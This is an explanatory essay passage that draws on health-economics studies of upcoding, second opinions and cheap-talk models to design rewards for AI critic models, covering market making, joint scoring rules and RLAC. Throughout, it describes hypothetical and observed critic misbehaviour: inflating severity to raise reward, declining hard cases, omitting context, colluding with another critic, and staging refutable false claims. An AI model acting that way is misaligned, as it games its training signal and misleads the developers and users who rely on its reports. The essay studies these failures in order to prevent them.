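The usual defence against such selection is to pay more for sicker patients. As the NBER's *Upcoding* explains, the US government introduced subsidies of this kind to stop insurers from cherry-picking the healthiest customers. But as Geruso and Layton (2014) point out in *Upcoding or Selection?*, insurers themselves report the diagnoses that determine their payments. Upcoding means reporting more illness than necessary in order to raise a payment.

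Hospitals were doing this decades ago. Medicare pays them a fixed price per admission that depends on the diagnosis, and many diagnoses come in two versions, with and without complications. Until 1988, Medicare automatically put patients aged 70 or over in the higher-priced version. It then dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices, which widened the price gap between the two versions much more for some diagnoses than for others.

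Dafny (2005) used this change in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* The reform greatly altered the prices for 43% of Medicare admissions but would not have made patients sicker. Hospitals nonetheless recorded more complications, especially where the price gap had grown most, and she estimated that this brought them several hundred million dollars a year in extra payments. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. She found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively, so the higher prices mostly changed what hospitals recorded.

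Private insurers are harder to study because their customers may really differ from other people. Medicare lets its members choose a private plan, and the government pays the plan according to a risk score based on each member's diagnoses. If members of private plans are healthier but the plans exaggerate how sick they are, the two effects can offset each other in a simple comparison of risk scores.

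Geruso and Layton separated upcoding from the effect of who joins private plans by looking at everyone in a local market. Suppose a county has 100 people with a true average risk score of 1.00, and 20 healthy ones, who average 0.70, belong to private plans. If 20 more people switch, the average changes within each group, but the county's average stays at 1.00 because nobody's health has changed. Now suppose private plans inflate their members' scores by 10%. The county's recorded average is 1.014 with the first 20 members. If the 40 members have a true average of 0.80 after the switch, the recorded average rises to 1.032. If a county's recorded average rises as more people join private plans, that is therefore a sign of upcoding.

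Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. They estimate that this costs the public billions of dollars. Plans owned by physicians had the highest scores, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015). In these plans, the doctors who record the diagnoses share in the revenue from them.

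Higher risk scores may be accurate, because an insurer that earns more when illness is recorded also has a reason to look for real conditions that traditional Medicare would leave unrecorded. Similarly, a critic that reports more faults after training may be finding real faults or inventing them. In both cases, someone has to check a sample of the claims to estimate how many are true.

### What carries over to a critic

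The upcoding studies apply wherever the critic supplies a number that goes into its own reward. Suppose a developer wants the critic to focus on important faults, and multiplies each improvement by the severity the critic reported, from 1 to 5. An improvement of 0.2 then gives a reward of 0.2 if the critic called the fault trivial and 1.0 if it called the same fault critical. GRPO would compare the two critiques and reinforce the exaggeration. UT News reports that Geruso's remedy for Medicare is to give less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. A developer can often go further and have the grader measure severity instead of the critic, for example by counting the tests that a fault causes to fail.

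Selecting easy cases is a smaller danger for critics like CTRL's, which must comment on every draft they receive. The danger would grow if a developer let a critic decline drafts and judged it by its average improvement on the rest. A critic that improves easy drafts by 0.4 and an equal number of hard ones by 0.1 could raise its average from 0.25 to 0.4 by declining the hard ones. Counting each declined draft as zero improvement would lower that average to 0.2 and remove the advantage.

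Much of the difficulty in paying people by results comes from needs that a critic doesn't have. A fund manager with a symmetric fee may avoid even worthwhile risks for fear of a bad year. A critic can receive negative rewards, and training on average reward doesn't make it particularly averse to risk, so a symmetric reward is much easier to apply to a critic than to a hedge fund. But a critic also has no career to protect. Some advisers avoid giving bad advice that their pay would reward because they fear losing their licence or future clients. The only restraints on a critic are the penalties the developer has built into training and habits from earlier training.

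Critics are also far easier to study. Each undercover visit to an adviser yields one observation, and economists had to wait for governments in Israel and the United States to change payments in ways they could study. A developer can train two copies of a critic with different rewards, give both the same thousands of drafts, and count how often each exaggerates, gambles or stays silent. Because the copies start out identical and see the same drafts, patient selection and simultaneous reforms can't distort the comparison. The developer would only need to repeat the training a few times to rule out luck.

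The size of the human effects is a poor guide to what such a test would find. Insurers inflated risk scores by 6% to 16% while facing audits, legal penalties and doctors' consciences. Training rewards a critic on every draft and can make a rewarded habit much more extreme. The mathematics tutor trained without a penalty gave away the solution in 89.5% of its conversations. But an insurer can work out from the payment rules which diagnoses pay best, while a critic has to find a rewarded habit by chance before training can reinforce it. The overcautious critics in *Critique-RL* failed to learn even the accurate judgement that would have raised their reward.

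## Do several critics, or a separate examiner, give more honest advice?

A second critic can make advice more honest if it can see the first critic's mistakes and is rewarded for exposing them. An examiner who earns nothing from the repair has less reason to recommend too much of it. But in human markets, separate examiners have recommended too little treatment, and second opinions have helped in some experiments but not others. Among the designs for models described here, only RLAC has improved language models through training. It rewards a critic for faults that an outside checker confirms.

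### Separating diagnosis from repair

A doctor who prescribes medicine but doesn't sell it gains nothing by overprescribing. Darby and Karni suggested in 1973 that separating diagnosis from treatment in this way could prevent fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain in their review *Credence goods in the literature* that whether separation is worthwhile depends on how much work the two jobs share. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without repeating the examination, but a mechanic may have to take an engine apart to find the fault, and a second mechanic would have to start again.

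In *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017) tested the idea in a laboratory. In one version of the game, the participant who treated the patient also chose the treatment. In the other, a different participant diagnosed the patient and prescribed for free, and so had no reason to prescribe too much or to be accurate. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, separation cut overtreatment by 26% but raised undertreatment by 19%, and the 5% gain in efficiency was not statistically significant.

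An examiner who has to work to find the fault therefore needs pay that depends on the result. But if only the customer can tell whether a cheap treatment worked, a customer who pays less after a failure can save money by falsely reporting one. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, show that hiring one expert to examine and another to repair solves this problem. Suppose the customer always pays 10 for the cheap treatment. If it works, the examiner gets 6 and the repairer gets 4. If it fails, the examiner gets 2 and the repairer gets 8. This gives the examiner a reason to look carefully, while the customer saves nothing by misreporting the result.

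A developer can give reward without spending money, so it doesn't need a second expert to balance the payments. But separating the adviser from the examiner could still help, because a critic's improvement reward depends on a repair that another model makes. Suppose one critic advises the reviser and is rewarded for the improvement, while a separate examiner lists the draft's faults and is rewarded for each one that a human expert confirms. This adds a reward to the private report suggested earlier, so the examiner would gain by reporting that the currency program logs card numbers. The expert would have to check at least a sample of the lists, and the examiner would still have no reason to report faults that the expert can't recognise.

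### Second opinions

A customer who distrusts one mechanic can ask another. Wolinsky (1993) found in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* that this kind of search can lead experts to specialise in different levels of service. Searching is more likely to keep experts honest when a second diagnosis is cheap, while their concern for their reputation matters more when it is expensive.

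The threat of a second opinion doesn't guarantee honesty, because the second expert may cheat too. Suppose half of all customers have a minor fault, the expensive repair costs 10 more than the cheap one, and a second visit costs 1. Mechanics must fix the fault, but they earn more from the expensive repair. Let $x$ be the share of customers with minor faults whom mechanics tell to buy the expensive repair. A customer who hears this recommendation can expect a second visit to save

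$$10 \cdot \frac{x}{1+x} \cdot (1-x)$$

The fraction is the chance that the fault is really minor, and $1-x$ is the chance that the second mechanic admits it. The saving equals the cost of the visit when $x$ is 0.13 or 0.77. At both rates of cheating, customers are willing to seek a second opinion often enough to limit it. In a third stable outcome, every mechanic cheats and no customer seeks a second opinion. Halving the cost of a visit lowers the smaller rate of cheating from 13% to 6% but raises the larger one from 77% to 89%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Sülzle and Wambach with the same three outcomes.

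Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, ran an experiment based on that model. Allowing patients to pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Making second opinions cheaper led patients to seek more of them but didn't reduce overtreatment further. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits used up the savings.

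Second opinions have had less effect outside the laboratory. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) sent customers to computer repair shops and found that revealing another expert's opinion did not make successful repairs more common or lower the average price. In the Zurich dentist experiment described earlier, dentists who heard that the patient had also sent the X-ray to dentists online recommended needless treatment 27% of the time, compared with 29% for the others, and the difference was not significant.

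Second opinions can also give experts a reason to work harder. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) considers experts who can skip the diagnosis and guess. The customer looks for two recommendations that match. With many possible repairs, two guesses almost never match, so agreement shows that both experts diagnosed the problem. But if every expert were careful, no customer would pay for a second opinion, and experts could then guess without being caught. Some guessing therefore persists, and price competition weakens the incentive to diagnose carefully.

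A second critique is inexpensive, so developers can always ask for one. But two critics based on the same model may make the same guess, in which case their agreement doesn't show that either checked. Suppose each critic misses a fault 30% of the time and flags 10% of correct drafts. If their errors are independent, counting a flag from either critic means missing only 9% of faults but flagging 19% of correct drafts. Requiring both to flag a draft cuts false alarms to 1% but means missing 51% of faults. If their errors are identical, the rates stay at 30% and 10% under either rule.

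### What two biased advisers reveal

Two critics that both gain from more revision have no reason to correct each other's exaggerations. In the earlier cheap-talk model, where severity runs from 0 to 1, a critic with bias $b$ wants $b$ more revision than the fault's severity calls for. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two such advisers who speak in turn. If both want more revision than the listener does, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one.

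If the advisers want opposite things, consulting both always helps. Suppose one critic has a bias of +0.1 and speaks first, while the other has a bias of −0.1 and can object. The listener accepts an objection only if the second critic would gain nothing by making it if the first report were true. This means that the objection must lower the reported severity by at least 0.2. Suppose the true severity is 0.5:

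- If the first critic reports 0.5, a valid objection has to say 0.3 or less. The second critic wants 0.4, so 0.3 is no better for it than 0.5, and it stays silent.
- If the first critic reports 0.6, the second can validly object that the severity is 0.4, which is exactly what it wants. The first critic ends up with 0.4 when honesty would have given it 0.5.

The first critic therefore does best by telling the truth. The method fails for reports below 0.2, which leave no room for a valid objection, so the listener can't tell mild faults apart. Krishna and Morgan show that allowing a rebuttal can make the advisers reveal everything.

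Two critics with the same improvement reward will usually have the same bias. If they report separately, the listener can follow whichever report is lower. This rule makes honesty possible but does little to maintain it. While one critic is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, but it loses nothing either, so its reports may drift upward during training. Once they have, the honest critic gains by exaggerating too, up to an exaggeration of 0.1 if both biases are 0.1.

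*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two advisers can reveal everything if there is more than one issue. Suppose a draft has a fault in its logic and another in its layout. One critic wants 0.1 too much revision of the logic, and the other wants 0.1 too much revision of the layout. The listener can ask the first critic only about the layout and the second only about the logic, so that each reports on the fault where it is unbiased. The result also covers critics that are biased about both faults. Each critic then reports the combination of the two severities on which it agrees with the listener, and the two reports together determine both severities.

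This result requires the critics to know the severities exactly and the listener to know each critic's bias. The biases can't point in the same or exactly opposite directions, which rules out two critics with the same reward. The basic result also assumes that severities have no upper or lower limit. The critics must not coordinate either, because both could gain by lying together. If each overstated by 0.05 the severity of the fault that the other cares about, both would end up about 0.07 from their preferred revision instead of 0.10.

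### Rewarding an adversary for changing a prediction

A reviser with frozen weights can't work out what each critic wants, so a developer may prefer to build the conflict into the rewards. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two models together. A predictor estimates how likely a person is to answer yes to a question after reading all the relevant arguments, and an adversary writes the arguments. Training works as follows:

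1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives a probability $p_t$.
2. The adversary writes an argument that will move the next prediction as far as possible from $p_t$.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction settles. The person then reads all the arguments and answers.
4. Training moves the predictor's estimates toward the person's answer, and rewards the adversary for each argument by $|p_{t+1} - p_t|$.

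The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The name comes from finance, where a market maker sets prices and traders profit when they foresee price changes. Here, the predictor acts as the market maker.

Suppose the question is whether a program has a bug, and the predictor's first estimate is 0.2. The adversary claims that the program crashes on an empty list. An inexperienced predictor moves to 0.8, and the adversary earns 0.6. In the next round, the adversary can earn another 0.6 by pointing to the line that handles empty lists, which moves the prediction back to 0.2. The person reads both arguments and answers no, so the predictor learns not to move in response to claims that a later argument will refute. False alarms then stop earning reward, while a report of a real bug still moves the prediction because nobody can refute it.

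The adversary must optimize only for its next reward. If it also optimized for later rewards, it could plan to collect 1.2 in reward by making a false claim and then refuting it. Hubinger also warns that it might release information in small pieces to keep collecting rewards. He proposes using the predictor to help detect such planning. The adversary could also expose lies by questioning a saved copy of the model that wrote an earlier argument, or by examining that copy's internal workings.

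The main objection is that the process finds what a person would believe after hearing the arguments, and that belief may be false. Hubinger acknowledges that people might find some false arguments more convincing than the true ones. The person must also be able to follow the whole case. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and a person can add only two at a time. In a debate, one model can claim a total for each half of the list, and its opponent can point to the half with the wrong total. After ten such steps, the person has only a single number to check. In the basic version of market making, the person has no reason to trust the claimed totals and would need to do about a thousand additions.

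Rewarding a statement's immediate effect can also encourage the speaker to leave things out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a claim raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 40%, but the claim together with its context raises it only to 20%. A speaker rewarded more for a larger change does better by omitting the context. A critic could similarly report that a function fails on empty lists without adding that the program never passes it one.

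Their remedy generalises market making to other decisions. Copies of a model speak in turn and receive rewards only after the exchange ends. The evaluator then uses everything said to judge how much each statement improved the decision, and subtracts a penalty for producing it. If a later speaker supplies context that an earlier claim left out, that claim loses its reward. In equilibrium, the first speaker therefore says something the others can't gain by challenging, and they stay silent. The number of speakers can't be fixed in advance, because a fixed group could coordinate to raise its total reward. The possibility that another speaker will expose them prevents this.

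The remedy can still discourage a critic from making a true statement that is hard to defend. Suppose a critic correctly reports a rare crash. A second speaker can easily cast doubt on the report by showing that the usual tests pass, while proving the crash would take more searching than the report is worth. The critic then does better by not reporting the crash.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with 16 language models, but prompted them instead of training them. The same model played both predictor and adversary. The exchange stopped after ten predictions, or sooner if the last three lay within 0.2 of one another. No person took part, because the questions came from five benchmarks with known answers.

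The final answers were more accurate than the first ones in most cases. The Qwen3 models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each benchmark. The GPT and Llama models gained at most 5 points on average, and both families did slightly worse on questions about justice. The largest GPT-family model with open weights, gpt-oss-120b, became less accurate on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than in debates between models.

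These results don't test the argument for honesty, which depends on how the two models adapt to each other in training. The experiments also lacked a control in which a model reconsidered its answer without an adversary, so some of the gain may come from trying again, as it does for revisers.

If a developer used market making to ask only whether a draft is faulty, one undeniable fault would settle the question. The adversary would therefore point out the most convincing fault, even if it was trivial, and would gain almost nothing by mentioning the rest. Asking separately about each requirement would reduce this problem. Market making would also miss a false claim if neither the adversary nor the person could see what was wrong with it, and that problem is harder to fix.

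### Making forecasters compete

As described earlier, an expert rewarded for accurate forecasts may steer the decision toward whatever is easiest to forecast. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by giving two or more forecasters the same task and rewarding each one only for being more accurate than the others. If $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s ordinary accuracy score, its reward is

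$$R_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters. The rewards always add up to zero. An easy decision raises everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains by bringing it about.

In the paper's example, a hospital must decide whether to give extra care to a type of patient. Extra care lowers their death rate from 90% to 20%. A forecaster working alone would gain by falsely claiming that 95% would die with extra care, because the hospital would then withhold it, and a death rate of 90% is easier to forecast than one of 20%.

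The table shows the results with two forecasters if the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each option. The accuracy score here is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecasts for extra care | Hospital's decision | First forecaster's reward | Second forecaster's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% will die | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| The first says 95%, the second 20% | Extra care | −1.91 | +1.91 |
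| Both say 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster loses if it lies while the other tells the truth. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 1.91 by telling the truth, so the lie isn't stable. Hudson proves that the decision maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that when the score treats all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rewards of this kind can achieve this, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

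The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If two forecasters both mistakenly believed that extra care would kill 95% of patients, both would score zero, and the hospital would never learn that they were wrong. Coordination is less of a problem, because forecasters can't raise a total that is always zero by working together. It can even help when the hospital averages three or more forecasts, since one honest forecaster may be unable to change the decision alone. The first version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, from December 2024, shows that the result still holds if groups can act together, because forecasters can then jointly gain by exposing someone else's damaging lie.

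Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models with an ordinary accuracy reward learned to steer the decision. Their forecasts for the chosen action improved, but their forecasts across all actions became much less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum reward, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. The zero-sum reward also worked on models that had already learned to steer decisions. Comparing two slightly different forecasts from one model removed this habit faster than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the decision.

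A developer could adapt this by having two critics forecast the scores of several possible revisions, then carrying out the one with the best forecast. A critic that exaggerated the benefit of fixing a nonexistent fault would lose reward to a more accurate rival. A critic that understated the benefit of a difficult repair to promote an easy one would also lose reward, at least if its rival's forecast led the reviser to try the difficult one. But the critics would have no incentive to mention a repair that isn't on the list or a fault that the grader can't detect. They would also be rewarded for correctly forecasting that a judge model will overrate padding.

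### Rewarding one confirmed fault

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, has the critic name a single probable fault instead of making a forecast. One model writes a text or program, and the critic points to something likely to be wrong, such as a factual claim in a biography or a test case that a program may fail. An outside checker then investigates only that point. The critic earns 1 if the checker confirms the fault and 0 otherwise, and the writer earns the reverse. Training updates both models, so the writer learns to avoid the faults that the critic finds, and the critic has to look for others. No model revises the output, and the critic's reward doesn't depend on any improvement.

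The alternative is to check everything, which takes a lot of work for a long text and is impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. The table compares the two approaches for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 writing eight-sentence biographies and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The code scores are averages across several benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | Checking every fact or available test | RLAC |
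|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts in biographies (%) | 65.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Facts checked during training | – | 438,949 | 76,800 |
| Average code score | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Tests run during training | – | 7.86 million | 192,000 |

Wrong facts per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while correct ones rose from 22.5 to 24.3. The gain in code was small, but RLAC achieved it with about 2,000 training problems, while the method that ran every available test used about 22,000.

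Training the critic helped. In an experiment with a smaller writer, 82.5% of the facts in the biographies were correct when the critic's weights were frozen, slightly more than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the writer with the frozen critic did this by saying less. Its number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8, while with the trained critic the number rose to 21.6. In the coding experiments, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the writer learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

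RLAC gives the critic no reward for false alarms, but the critic can't learn to stay silent because it must always name a fault. On a perfect draft, every answer is a false alarm and earns zero. By the 16th round of training on biographies, about 60% of the facts the trained critic flagged were correct. Fewer than one in five facts in the final biographies were wrong, so the critic still found errors about twice as often as random picks would have. About 81% of the facts the frozen critic flagged were correct, which is hardly better than chance. A developer who wanted fewer false alarms could let the critic approve a draft for a fixed reward, such as 0.3. The critic would then do best to name a fault only when it was more than 30% sure.

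The reward also favours the fault the critic is most sure of over the most serious one. A critic that is 90% sure of a wrong date and 60% sure of a false accusation can expect more reward for reporting the date. Training the writer partly corrects this, because once the writer gets its dates right, the critic has to report something else. But if the writer can't learn to avoid a trivial error, the critic can keep reporting it and never mention the accusation. A developer could multiply the reward by the fault's severity, as long as the checker, not the critic, rates the severity.

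RLAC depends heavily on its checker. When the experimenters replaced the checker's results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. A fault that the checker can't confirm never earns reward, so the critic learns to leave it out. The critic and the writer can't both gain by coordinating, because their rewards add up to 1, but they began as copies of the same model and may make the same factual errors. If the critic misses a false claim, the checker never examines it. A developer could measure how often this happens by having the checker examine a random sample of the claims that the critic didn't send.
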